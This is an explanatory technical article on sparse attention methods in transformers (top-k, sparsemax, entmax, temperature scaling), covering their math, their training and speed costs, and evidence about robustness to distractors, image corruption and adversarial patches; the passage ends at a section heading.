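# Sparse Attention and Robustness to Noisy Inputs: Methods, Evidence and Evaluation Under Distribution Shift

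## Why does input noise pass through self-attention?

Sparse attention is a family of modifications to the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models and many image classifiers. A transformer splits its input into units called tokens and updates each token with a weighted average of information from the tokens in the input, an operation called self-attention. The usual form of self-attention gives every token some weight, even irrelevant or damaged ones. Sparse attention gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero. Engineers mostly use it to save computation, but some researchers also expect it to make models more robust, meaning that their answers stay correct when the input is noisy. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends a lot on what kind of noise is meant and how it passes through self-attention.

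### Queries, keys and values

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied nearly the same network to images and called it the vision transformer, or ViT. ViT cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches of $P \times P$ pixels and turns each of the $N = HW/P^2$ patches into a token. For example, an image of $224 \times 224$ pixels cut into patches of $16 \times 16$ pixels becomes 196 tokens.

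Each token enters the network as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Self-attention multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. A library catalogue is a loose comparison. The query works like a search term, the key like a catalogue entry, and the value like the contents of the book. To update token $i$, the network compares its query with the key of every token $j$ and computes an attention score:

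$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, stops the scores from growing as $d$ increases. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$, so with $d = 64$ a typical unscaled score would be around 8 in size instead of 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores that large make the gradient almost zero.

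A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives the formula in its familiar form:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

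A layer runs several copies of this operation, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight heads per layer. The layer combines their outputs and adds the result to the token's previous vector, which is called a residual connection. A small network then processes each token separately, and the next layer repeats these steps on the updated tokens.

### Every token contributes

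The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so softmax gives some weight to every token with a finite score. The standard exception is the mask in models that generate text from left to right, which sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity and so gives them zero weight. This mask depends only on a token's position, not its relevance.

A very small weight sounds harmless, and a single one usually is. The trouble comes from having many. Suppose that one relevant token scores 4 points above all the others, and that the others tie. Its weight is

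$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + n - 1}$$

For $n = 50$ tokens this is about 0.53, for the 196 patches of a standard image it is 0.22, and for 1,000 tokens it is 0.05. The relevant token and its score are the same in each case, but as the number of other tokens grows, together they take more of the weight. To keep a weight of 0.53 among 1,000 tokens, the relevant token would need a lead of about 7 points.

A lead of 4 points is realistic. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to two of Google's Gemma language models and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 points in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. With a gap of 5.7, no token among 4,000 can receive more than about 7% of the weight. But heads varied widely, and the largest gap in the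 larger model was nearly 33 points, enough for one token to receive almost all the weight. Dilution is therefore a problem for some heads and not for others, although the same paper proves that softmax weights must eventually spread out across tokens as the input grows.

*Differential Transformer* (2024) reports further evidence of this from a retrieval task, in which an ordinary transformer had to find an answer inside a long context. When the answer was at the very end, the transformer gave it 0.09 of the attention and gave the irrelevant context 0.49.

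Attention weight on irrelevant tokens may do little damage if their values roughly cancel or hardly vary from one input to the next. Because the weights must sum to one, a head must still distribute its weight when no token is relevant, and much of it often goes to the first token of the text. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) cites a model in which the first token received 47% of the attention until a learned gate on the attention output brought this below 5%. *KVT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a more worrying case, in which irrelevant image patches receive small weights but still contribute to the representation of the object. Depth makes this harder to undo, because after one layer of softmax attention every token contains a little of every other token it could attend to. A later layer that gives a background patch zero weight therefore still receives traces of it through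 the patches it keeps.

### Distractors, corruption and adversarial perturbation

The literature uses "noise" for at least three problems, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A distractor is an intact but irrelevant part of the input. The "noisy tokens" of Wang and colleagues are distractors (their examples are cluttered backgrounds and occlusion). So is the irrelevant context in *Differential Transformer*, which calls the attention weight on this context "attention noise". The tokens that matter are undamaged, so the model only has to give them more of the weight.

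Corruption, such as blur, fog or the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, degrades the input without changing its correct label. It generally damages the relevant tokens as well as the irrelevant ones.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that somebody has computed in order to make the model err. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate it from corruption formally. Take a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a set $C$ of corruptions, each drawn about as often as it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is an average over those corruptions,

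$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

while adversarial robustness concerns the worst change $\delta$ within a size limit $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x + \delta) = y)$$

A model can do well against one kind of input perturbation and badly against another. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) gives evidence that improving robustness to adversarial perturbations does not necessarily improve robustness to common corruptions.

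Sparse attention is a natural remedy for distractors. In the example with 50 tokens, keeping only the five highest scores (a method called top-k attention, here with k = 5) raises the relevant token's weight from 0.53 to 0.93. The arithmetic assumes that the relevant token is among the five, and corruption threatens exactly that assumption. Scores come from queries and keys, and queries and keys come from the corrupted tokens. If corruption shifts a query by $\delta_q$ and a key by $\delta_k$, the dot product becomes

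$$(q + \delta_q)\cdot(k + \delta_k) = q \cdot k + \delta_q \cdot k + q \cdot \delta_k + \delta_q \cdot \delta_k$$

and the last three terms can reorder the ranking. Say the relevant token's lead over the ordinary background shrinks from 4 points to 1, while five background tokens rise by 2 points. Softmax still gives the relevant token about 0.03. Top-5 attention gives it nothing. Neither is a good outcome, but softmax at least leaves later layers something to work with. Even a perfect selection would leave two routes open to corruption, since the values of the selected tokens are themselves degraded and the residual connection carries each token's own damage forward whatever the attention weights are.

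This reordering happens in trained models. In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) compared attention on clean and corrupted versions of the same images, using a vision transformer designed for robustness. Adding Gaussian noise could completely change which tokens received high attention. Across ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attention patterns for clean and corrupted images had very little similarity.

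Softmax attention can nonetheless filter some corruption when part of the image is intact. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested this by damaging only some of an image's 196 patches. They compared DeiT-small, a vision transformer, with ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size that they trained in the same way. They either applied common corruptions, such as noise and blur, at the highest severity, or attacked the network by optimising the pixels of one or more patches to cause a mistake. Starting with images that both networks classified correctly, they counted how many each got wrong after the damage.

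| Change to the image | DeiT-small errors (%) | ResNet50 errors (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 32 patches corrupted | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 96 patches corrupted | 7.4 | 18.2 |
| 160 patches corrupted | 22.1 | 43.4 |
| All 196 patches corrupted | 38.9 | 49.8 |
| 1 adversarial patch | 61.5 | 30.6 |
| 2 adversarial patches | 95.4 | 59.3 |
| 4 adversarial patches | 100 | 87.2 |

When about half the patches were corrupted, the transformer made well under half as many errors as the convolutional network. Its relative advantage shrank when every patch was corrupted, as expected if it had been relying on the intact ones. Visualisations in which the transformer attended less to corrupted patches covering the object also support this explanation, but they are example images and therefore weaker evidence than the error counts.

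A single adversarial patch covering about 0.5% of the image reversed the comparison. The patch attracted attention, and an attacker who can raise a patch's score can get it through any filter that selects by score. Gu and colleagues propose flattening the softmax weights so that no single patch can dominate, which is the opposite of making attention sparse.

### Sparsity for selection and sparsity for speed

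Most current work on sparse attention aims to save money on computation and does not address noise. Ordinary (dense) attention compares every token with every other, so the number of scores grows with the square of the input's length. A text of 100,000 tokens has ten billion pairs for each head in each layer. Sparse attention skips most of these pairs, which greatly reduces the computation.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a sparse attention method designed to match dense attention. A lightweight scoring module picks 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, from contexts of up to 128,000, and the main attention runs only over those. DeepSeek trained the module to match the weights of dense attention. In its tests, the sparse model performed about as well as its dense predecessor at lower cost, and scored four points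 higher on one long-context test. Later work has the same aim. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) lets each layer use the tokens that an earlier layer's module selected. With this change, DeepSeek-V3.2 generates text up to 14.5% faster than with IndexCache, a rival method that also keeps the module in only some of the layers. *Stratified Sparse Attention* (2026) tries to approximate the output of dense attention. If dense attention puts weight on irrelevant text, a faithful approximation will too, so matching a dense model is good evidence about a sparse method's efficiency but little evidence about how it handles noise.

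When the purpose is selection, the sparse model is supposed to beat the dense one, though the two motives can coincide. *Composing Sparse Attention via Learned Grouping* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts tokens into learned groups and lets distant tokens interact only if they share a group. After fine-tuning on books, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters had a perplexity of 30.3 with this sparse attention and 31.4 with dense attention (lower perplexity means better text prediction). The sparse version was slightly worse at 774 million parameters (20.7 against 20.4) and at 1.5 billion (19.7 against 19.3). A separate test varied the number of groups per token after training and found that cutting too many interactions made prediction much worse. The 124-million-parameter model's perplexity was 41.3 when each token belonged to two of four groups and 82.9 when it belonged to one. The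 test text was ordinary prose, so even the favourable result concerns distractors at most.

### Distribution shift and the robustness hypothesis

Distribution shift occurs when the data a model sees in use differ from its training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes this as $p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$ and distinguishes changes in the inputs, in the frequency of the labels, and in the relation between inputs and labels. Covariate shift matters most here. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, that leaves the relation of label to input, $P(Y \mid X)$, unchanged. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) counts corrupted, adversarial and naturally occurring shifts as covariate shift. The definition fits heavy corruption only approximately, because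 thick enough fog makes a wolf and a husky look the same, so the image no longer determines the label.

Distractors need not involve a distribution shift, since cluttered backgrounds are also common in training photographs. A change in input length can be a shift, however, and Veličković and colleagues treat inputs with more items than any training example as out-of-distribution.

The robustness hypothesis is that a transformer that uses content to identify irrelevant tokens and gives them zero weight will lose less accuracy on noisy or shifted inputs than the same transformer with softmax. The intuition is that a disturbance has fewer paths to spread when fewer tokens interact. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) examines this intuition mathematically for sparsity patterns that don't depend on content, and obtains stability guarantees very similar to those for dense attention.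 If sparsity helps, the benefit probably has to come from choosing the right tokens, not just from using fewer of them.

Sparse attention should also help only when there is attention on irrelevant inputs to remove. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced softmax with entmax, which gives low scores a weight of exactly zero, in the last layer of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The modified model was then used to label regions of photographs. When the scores were computed in a way that spread attention widely, entmax raised the overlap between predicted and true regions from 33.2% to 42.6%. The overlap fell from 45.3% to 42.5% with another way of computing the scores, which already concentrated attention on the right object. *Integral Transformer* (2025) likewise argues from language-model experiments that attention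 noise should not be removed completely.

Those results come from clean inputs. Fewer studies directly test perturbed inputs. *SPOT* (2025), which discards less informative image tokens, notes that earlier work on such methods focused on standard ImageNet performance and paid comparatively little attention to robustness. The hypothesis is most plausible for distractors in models with diffuse attention. For corruption, it also depends on the right tokens still scoring highest after the noise has altered the scores.

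## How can attention give some inputs a weight of exactly zero?

The most direct way to give irrelevant tokens zero weight is to keep the attention scores and replace softmax, the step that turns them into weights. Top-k attention, sparsemax and entmax all do this, giving zero weight to tokens whose scores fall below a cutoff. They set the cutoff differently, which affects how well a model trains, how fast it runs and how much a small change in one score can matter.

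Suppose a query attends to five tokens with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.2, 0.0 and −0.5, and only the first two look relevant. Softmax gives the tokens weights of about 0.50, 0.30, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.04, so 19% of the weight goes to the three low-scoring tokens.

### Keeping the k highest scores

Top-k attention keeps the k highest scores for each query, sets the others to minus infinity and then applies softmax as usual. Write $z_j$ for the score of token $j$, $p_j$ for its weight and $T$ for the set of the k highest-scoring tokens. Then

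$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l \in T} e^{z_l}} \quad \text{if } j \in T, \qquad p_j = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

With k = 2, the example's weights are 0.62, 0.38, 0, 0 and 0. The first two weights have the same ratio as under softmax, because top-k only removes terms from the denominator.

*Explicit Sparse Transformer* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2019) tested top-k attention on machine translation using BLEU, which scores the overlap between a translation and a human reference. Top-k attention raised BLEU from 30.6 to 31.1 for English to Vietnamese, and by 0.3 for two other language pairs. Of the values tried between 4 and 32, k = 8 gave the most consistent improvement. The gain may not come only from ignoring noise. On the Vietnamese validation set, softmax alone scored 27.4, top-k throughout scored 27.8, and top-k in training followed by ordinary softmax scored 27.7. The differences are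 small, but they suggest that top-k partly works as a regulariser, a constraint that makes the model learn better, and that dropping tokens at test time adds little.

Top-k has two drawbacks. It keeps the same number of tokens whatever their scores. Top-2 would still keep the second token if the first scored 10, and would still drop three tokens if all five scores were nearly equal. Its weights can also change abruptly. If the third token's score rose from just below 1.5 to just above it, its weight would jump from 0 to 0.38, and the second token's weight would fall from 0.38 to 0.

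### Projecting the scores

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016) proposed in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, lets the scores determine how many tokens survive. It starts from the probability simplex, the set $\Delta$ of all lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Every valid set of attention weights is a point in the simplex, and sparsemax picks the point closest to the scores:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p \in \Delta}{\arg\min}\ \|p - z\|^2$$

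With two tokens, the simplex is the line segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Scores of (2.0, 1.5) project to (0.75, 0.25), which is on the segment. Scores of (3.0, 1.5) would project beyond its end, so the closest valid point is the endpoint (1, 0), and the second token gets a weight of exactly zero. With more tokens, the simplex has more edges and corners that scores can project onto, each corresponding to a set of zero weights.

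The solution subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

$$p_j = \max(z_j - \tau,\ 0)$$

The remaining task is to find the $\tau$ that makes the weights sum to one. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, $z_{(1)} \geq z_{(2)} \geq \dots$, and find the largest $k$ for which

$$1 + k z_{(k)} > \sum_{j=1}^{k} z_{(j)}$$

The threshold is then

$$\tau = \frac{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} z_{(j)}\right) - 1}{k}$$

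The condition holds when the $k$-th score would be above the threshold if only the top $k$ tokens had nonzero weight. In the example, it holds for $k = 1$ (3 > 2) and $k = 2$ (4 > 3.5) but fails for $k = 3$ (1.6 < 3.7). So two tokens get nonzero weight, $\tau = (3.5 - 1)/2 = 1.25$, and the weights are 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.

No weight can exceed one, so the threshold is never more than one point below the highest score. Sparsemax therefore gives zero weight to every token that scores at least one point below the highest, and adding more such tokens doesn't reduce the other weights as it does in softmax. Adding 1,000 tokens with a score of 0 to the example reduces the first token's softmax weight from 0.50 to 0.007, but its sparsemax weight stays at 0.75 and its top-2 weight at 0.62.

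The drawback is greater sensitivity to the scores of the tokens that keep nonzero weight. Martins and Astudillo prove that the difference between two tokens' sparsemax weights can be up to the difference between their scores, but only up to half that difference with softmax. Sparsemax weights can change quickly as the scores change, but they change continuously. Top-k weights can jump, and the difference between them has no such limit, because two tokens with almost identical scores can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

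### From softmax to sparsemax

A one-point cutoff is severe because score gaps of several points are normal in trained language models. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Peters, Niculae and Martins, 2019) introduced entmax, a family of normalisers between softmax and sparsemax. The derivation also shows why softmax never produces a zero.

Softmax is the solution to an optimisation problem. Among all valid sets of weights, it maximises

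$$\sum_j p_j z_j + H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

The first term is largest when all the weight is on the highest-scoring token. The second term, the Shannon entropy, is largest when the weight is spread evenly. The slope of $-p_j \log p_j$ becomes infinite as $p_j$ approaches zero, so moving a tiny amount of weight onto a token that has none always increases the total, however low that token's score. The optimal weights are therefore never exactly zero.

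Entmax replaces the Shannon entropy with the Tsallis entropy, which has an adjustable parameter $\alpha > 1$:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha - 1)} \sum_j \left(p_j - p_j^\alpha\right)$$

Its slope at zero is $1/(\alpha(\alpha-1))$, which is finite, so a low enough score can now outweigh the benefit of spreading. To find the best weights, introduce a multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that they sum to one. For every token with positive weight, the slope of the objective must equal $\lambda$:

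$$z_j + \frac{1 - \alpha p_j^{\alpha - 1}}{\alpha(\alpha - 1)} = \lambda$$

Multiplying by $\alpha - 1$ and collecting the constants into a single threshold, $\tau = (\alpha-1)\lambda - 1/\alpha$, gives $p_j^{\alpha-1} = (\alpha-1)z_j - \tau$. Where the right-hand side is zero or negative, the best weight is zero. The full rule is

$$p_j = \max\left((\alpha - 1) z_j - \tau,\ 0\right)^{1/(\alpha - 1)}$$

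As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes softmax. At $\alpha = 2$, the objective equals $-\frac{1}{2}\|p - z\|^2$ plus a constant, so maximising it gives the probability vector $p$ closest to $z$, which is sparsemax.

At $\alpha = 1.5$, halfway between softmax and sparsemax, the rule halves the scores, subtracts the threshold $\tau$, sets negative results to zero and squares the rest. The example's halved scores are 1.0, 0.75, 0.1, 0 and −0.25. If only the first two tokens get nonzero weight, then $(1 - \tau)^2 + (0.75 - \tau)^2 = 1$, which gives $\tau \approx 0.179$. The other three halved scores are below this threshold, so those tokens get a weight of exactly zero, and the first two get about 0.67 and 0.33.

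The table compares these results, and includes softmax at a lower temperature.

| Normaliser | Score 2.0 | Score 1.5 | Score 0.2 | Score 0.0 | Score −0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Top-2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

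Entmax always gives a token zero weight if its score is at least $1/(\alpha-1)$ below the highest score. This gap is 2 at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 5 at $\alpha = 1.2$. Tokens with a smaller gap may also get zero weight, depending on the other scores.

Sparser attention did not always improve accuracy in the first experiments. Peters and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, to produce inflected word forms such as "drawn" from "draw". With plenty of training data and an ordinary softmax output, accuracy was 93.2% with softmax attention, 92.3% with entmax at $\alpha = 1.5$ and 91.0% with sparsemax. With less data, both sparse versions were slightly more accurate than softmax. Using entmax for the network's output probabilities, a separate change from making its attention sparse, gave larger and more reliable gains.

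The best $\alpha$ may also differ between attention heads. Correia, Niculae and Martins (*Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, 2019) let each head in a translation model learn its own value between 1 and 2. They derived how the weights change with $\alpha$, so that $\alpha$ could be trained like any other parameter. Most heads first moved towards softmax ($\alpha = 1$), and some reversed after about a thousand steps. In one head, $\alpha$ fell to about 1.3 and then rose close to 2, making it one of the sparsest. By the end of training, the heads that attend to the source sentence had split into a very sparse group and a much denser one. The heads that attend to the translation so far stayed denser, possibly because they have fewer tokens to choose from.

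The effect on translation quality was mostly small. Learning $\alpha$ beat softmax by 0.1 to 0.2 BLEU on three language pairs and by 0.9 on the fourth, English to German. Fixing $\alpha$ at 1.5 for every head did better than learning it on two pairs, but slightly worse than softmax on English to German. Many heads stayed dense when $\alpha$ was learned, which counts against making every head sparse.

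### Lowering the temperature

If the trouble with softmax is that it spreads weight too widely, there is a simpler fix. Divide every score by a temperature $T$ below 1 before applying softmax:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

Lowering the softmax temperature $T$ widens the gaps between scores. At $T = 0.5$, the three low-scoring tokens in the example fall from 19% of the weight to under 4%. A lower temperature can shrink unwanted weights without making them exactly zero, as can differential attention, which subtracts one set of softmax weights from another.

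A lower temperature also widens the gap between the two relevant tokens. At $T = 0.25$, the three low-scoring tokens have a total weight of only 0.001, but the second token's weight has fallen from 0.30 to 0.12. Entmax at $\alpha = 1.5$ gives the low-scoring tokens zero weight and leaves the second token with 0.33. A fixed temperature also only delays dilution as more tokens are added. With 1,000 extra tokens at a score of 0, the first token's weight at $T = 0.5$ is about 0.05.

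Another reason to doubt that temperature adds much in a model trained from scratch is that the model learns the matrices that produce queries and keys, and doubling all the queries has the same effect as halving the temperature. A softmax transformer can therefore already learn to sharpen its attention if that lowers its training loss, but it cannot learn to produce exact zeros. Temperature can also be combined with entmax, as in some language-model work where entmax has a temperature that depends on the input's length.

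### Results on clean images

In the best-known test of top-k attention in vision, Wang and colleagues put it into 13 models from 11 families of vision transformer in 2021. They called it k-NN attention, after k nearest neighbours. ImageNet accuracy rose for every model, by 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, with a median gain of 0.3. Two of the smallest models gained the most, with DeiT-Tiny going from 72.2% to 73.0% and So-ViT-7 from 76.2% to 77.0%. Swin-Tiny gained the least, from 81.2% to 81.3%. A different random seed could easily produce a gain of 0.1 or 0.2 points in one model, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all 13.

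The best k was surprisingly large. DeiT-Tiny did best with k = 100 out of 196 tokens, and two of the three other models in that test also did best with about half the tokens. The exception was Visformer-Tiny, which did best with 150 of 196 tokens in its first stage and 45 of 49 in its second. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's many convolutional layers, which mix neighbouring patches before attention starts and so make irrelevant ones harder to pick out. The successful versions discarded at most about half the tokens, a much milder cut than keeping 8 words of a sentence, so a relevant token could rank fairly low and still be kept.

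Wang and colleagues also tried lowering the temperature in DeiT-Tiny. The best setting reached 72.5%, so sharpening alone accounted for 0.3 of the 0.8-point gain, and very low temperatures made training crash. This suggests that removing tokens has an effect beyond sharpening, although the evidence is a half-point difference in one small model.

Zohra and colleagues made a similar comparison in their CLIP experiments without any retraining, so differences in training cannot explain the result. The scores are again the overlap between predicted and true regions.

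| Last-layer attention | Smaller CLIP model (%) | Larger CLIP model (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Softmax | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 19.4 | 8.9 |
| Random tokens removed | 13.4 | 6.1 |
| Entmax, α = 1.2 | 21.8 | 10.9 |

The random version removed as many tokens as entmax but brought no improvement, so the benefit depends on which tokens are removed. Adjusting the temperature gave over half of entmax's improvement in both models. The comparison includes only one temperature, so a better-tuned one might have come closer. On a separate test of recognising fine details in image regions, entmax scored slightly below softmax in the smaller model and above it in the larger one.

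Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, trained a vision transformer from scratch with entmax at $\alpha = 1.5$ in every layer. A simple classifier on top of the trained network reached 70.1% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.5% for softmax. Adding four spare tokens to the softmax model, a common remedy for noisy patch features, raised accuracy almost as much, to 70.0%. Entmax had a larger advantage when the task was to label every part of an image. On one standard dataset, the overlap score was 42.8% with softmax, 44.3% with softmax plus the spare tokens, and 48.8% with entmax. Su trained only one size of model and did not repeat the runs with other seeds.

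These results all come from clean images, so they are evidence about distractors but not about corruption. Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that top-k filters out noisy patches, but their main experiments do not include corrupted images.

### What zeros cost in training

Neural networks learn by following gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. A token with a weight of exactly zero is a problem because, if its score is well below the cutoff, changing the score slightly doesn't change the loss, so the gradient for that score is zero.

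For entmax, Peters and colleagues derive the exact form. Let $u_i = p_i^{2-\alpha}$ for tokens with positive weight, and $u_i = 0$ for the rest. Then

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = u_i \delta_{ij} - \frac{u_i u_j}{\sum_l u_l}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Whenever token $i$ or token $j$ has zero weight, the whole expression is zero. In the example, raising the third token's score increases its softmax weight at a rate of 0.076 per point. Under top-2, entmax and sparsemax the rate is zero. If the third token were in fact the one that mattered, softmax would get a signal to raise its score, and the sparse methods would get none from this query. They could still recover indirectly, because all queries share the same learned matrices and some other query may attend to the token.

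Sparsemax ($\alpha = 2$) discards a bit more information than entmax with a smaller $\alpha$, whose gradient depends on the sizes of the nonzero weights. In sparsemax, every token with a nonzero weight has $u_i = 1$, so the gradient is the same for weights of (0.99, 0.01, 0) as for (0.5, 0.5, 0).

How much this matters seems to depend on how much of the input the model drops. In Correia and colleagues' training runs, some heads moved towards softmax early on, which fits the idea that dense attention is useful while a model is still learning what is relevant. But Wang and colleagues found that top-k attention sped up early training. After 10 epochs (passes through the training images), DeiT-Small had 31.3% accuracy with top-k attention and 29.1% without it, and the gap had shrunk to 0.2 points by epoch 300. Their top-k attention kept about half the tokens for each query, so most tokens probably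 still received a gradient from many queries.

Large language models drop a far greater share of tokens, and researchers give the problem more attention there. *SSA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of training with top-k attention alone. Dropped tokens provide no learning signal at that step, and because they are left out of the normalisation, training does less to push their scores down. The second weakness shows up if the model is later run with full attention. *SSA* therefore chooses between full and sparse attention at random at each training step, and also trains the outputs of the two to agree. *SAS* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It compares training in which only the selected blocks of text receive their own gradient with training in which all blocks do. The first starts out worse but catches up, at several model sizes.

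Some language models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, use a separate scoring module to choose which tokens the main attention sees. The module's scores don't enter into the attention weights, so the ordinary training loss gives the module no gradient. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) trains the module to imitate the main attention's weights, and starts with a warm-up phase so that early selections aren't random. *UNIQUE* (2026) replaces the hard cutoff during training with a smooth one centred between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest scores. Tokens that score near the cutoff then get the strongest gradients, and training pushes their scores away from it. This might also make the selection more stable when noise disturbs the scores, though the method's purpose is efficiency.

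Top-k attention also requires choosing k, and the good values above range from 8 words to three quarters of an image's patches. Entmax requires $\alpha$ instead, which is easier to set because the number of tokens with nonzero weight still adapts to each query and the model can learn $\alpha$.

### Speed

Plain top-k attention does not save much computation, because it has to compute all the scores before it can rank them, but it is only slightly slower than softmax. In the translation tests of Zhao and colleagues, top-k trained at 48,000 tokens per second and softmax at 49,000. Entmax trained at 40,000 with $\alpha = 1.5$ and at only 13,000 with a learned $\alpha$. Entmax's speed depends heavily on the implementation. Correia and colleagues measured it at 90% of softmax's speed with a fixed $\alpha$ and 75% with a learned one.

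Entmax is slower than softmax because it has to find a threshold. Softmax needs only the sum of the exponentials, which a program can compute in one pass over the tokens. FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for softmax attention, relies on this to process the input in small blocks that fit into a graphics processor's fastest memory. The entmax threshold depends on which tokens get nonzero weight, and that depends on all the scores. For $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 2$, a program can find the threshold exactly by sorting the scores, but sorting is slow on graphics processors. The general method is bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval containing the threshold and goes through the scores again each time.

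*AdaSplash* (Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins, 2025) replaced bisection with a method that also uses the equation's slope and curvature, and falls back on bisection when a step goes wrong. At $\alpha = 1.5$, this method needed 3 steps where bisection needed 23, and in a test on random scores it was about 15 times faster. AdaSplash also skips blocks in which every weight is zero. Computing the attention output was still slower than with FlashAttention, because the program must read the keys at least two extra times.

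*AdaSplash-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap further by first sorting the scores into a coarse histogram that fits in the processor's fastest memory. The histogram gives an estimate of the threshold that is never too high, so it cannot wrongly exclude a token, and one or two more steps are usually enough to find the threshold. Computing the output can still take longer than with softmax, but computing the gradients, which takes most of the training time, is faster because tokens with zero weight have none. A training step is at least as fast as with FlashAttention-2 once more than about 60% of the blocks are entirely zero, and can be more than twice as fast at very high sparsity. The tests ran on an Nvidia A6000 and did not include FlashAttention-3, which is tuned for a newer generation of processors.

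When generating text, a model produces one token at a time and spends much of its time reading stored keys and values from memory. *EntmaxKV* (Duarte, Couceiro and Treviso, 2026) uses entmax's exact zeros to reduce this reading. Skipping tokens under entmax causes no error as long as all those with positive weight are read, whereas skipping any token under softmax changes the output at least slightly. The method divides the stored tokens into pages and uses a short summary of each page to estimate which pages might contain a token above the threshold. With a million tokens of context, it was up to 2.88 times faster than full softmax attention and 5.5 times faster than full entmax.

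These savings depend on long inputs. An image of 196 patches fills only about 16 of the 64-by-64 blocks AdaSplash-2 uses, and few of them are likely to be entirely zero. For an image classifier with inputs of that size, the reason to use entmax has to be better or more robust predictions.

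## When does dropping small weights reduce error, and when does it add error?

Dropping a token improves the attention output if the token was pulling it away from the right answer, and does harm if the token carried part of that answer. Ruiz Williams (2026), in *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding*, gives an exact expression for the size of the pull. Split the tokens into those that top-k attention keeps and those it drops, and let $\varepsilon$ be the total softmax weight of the dropped ones. Write $o_{\text{kept}}$ and $o_{\text{dropped}}$ for the weighted average of the values within each group. The softmax output is

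$$o_{\text{full}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,o_{\text{kept}} + \varepsilon\, o_{\text{dropped}}$$

so dropping tokens changes the output by

$$o_{\text{kept}} - o_{\text{full}} = \varepsilon\,(o_{\text{kept}} - o_{\text{dropped}}).$$

The change is small if the dropped tokens had little weight, or if their average value was close to that of the kept ones. The formula doesn't show whether the change is an improvement. Take the earlier example with scores of 2.0, 1.5, 0.2, 0.0 and −0.5, and suppose the value is 1 for each of the two relevant tokens and 0 for each of the other three. The correct output is 1. Softmax gives 0.81 and top-2 gives 1, so dropping three tokens removes an error of 0.19. But if the third token held a detail that the task needs, top-2 would remove that detail completely.

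### The lemmas behind k-NN attention

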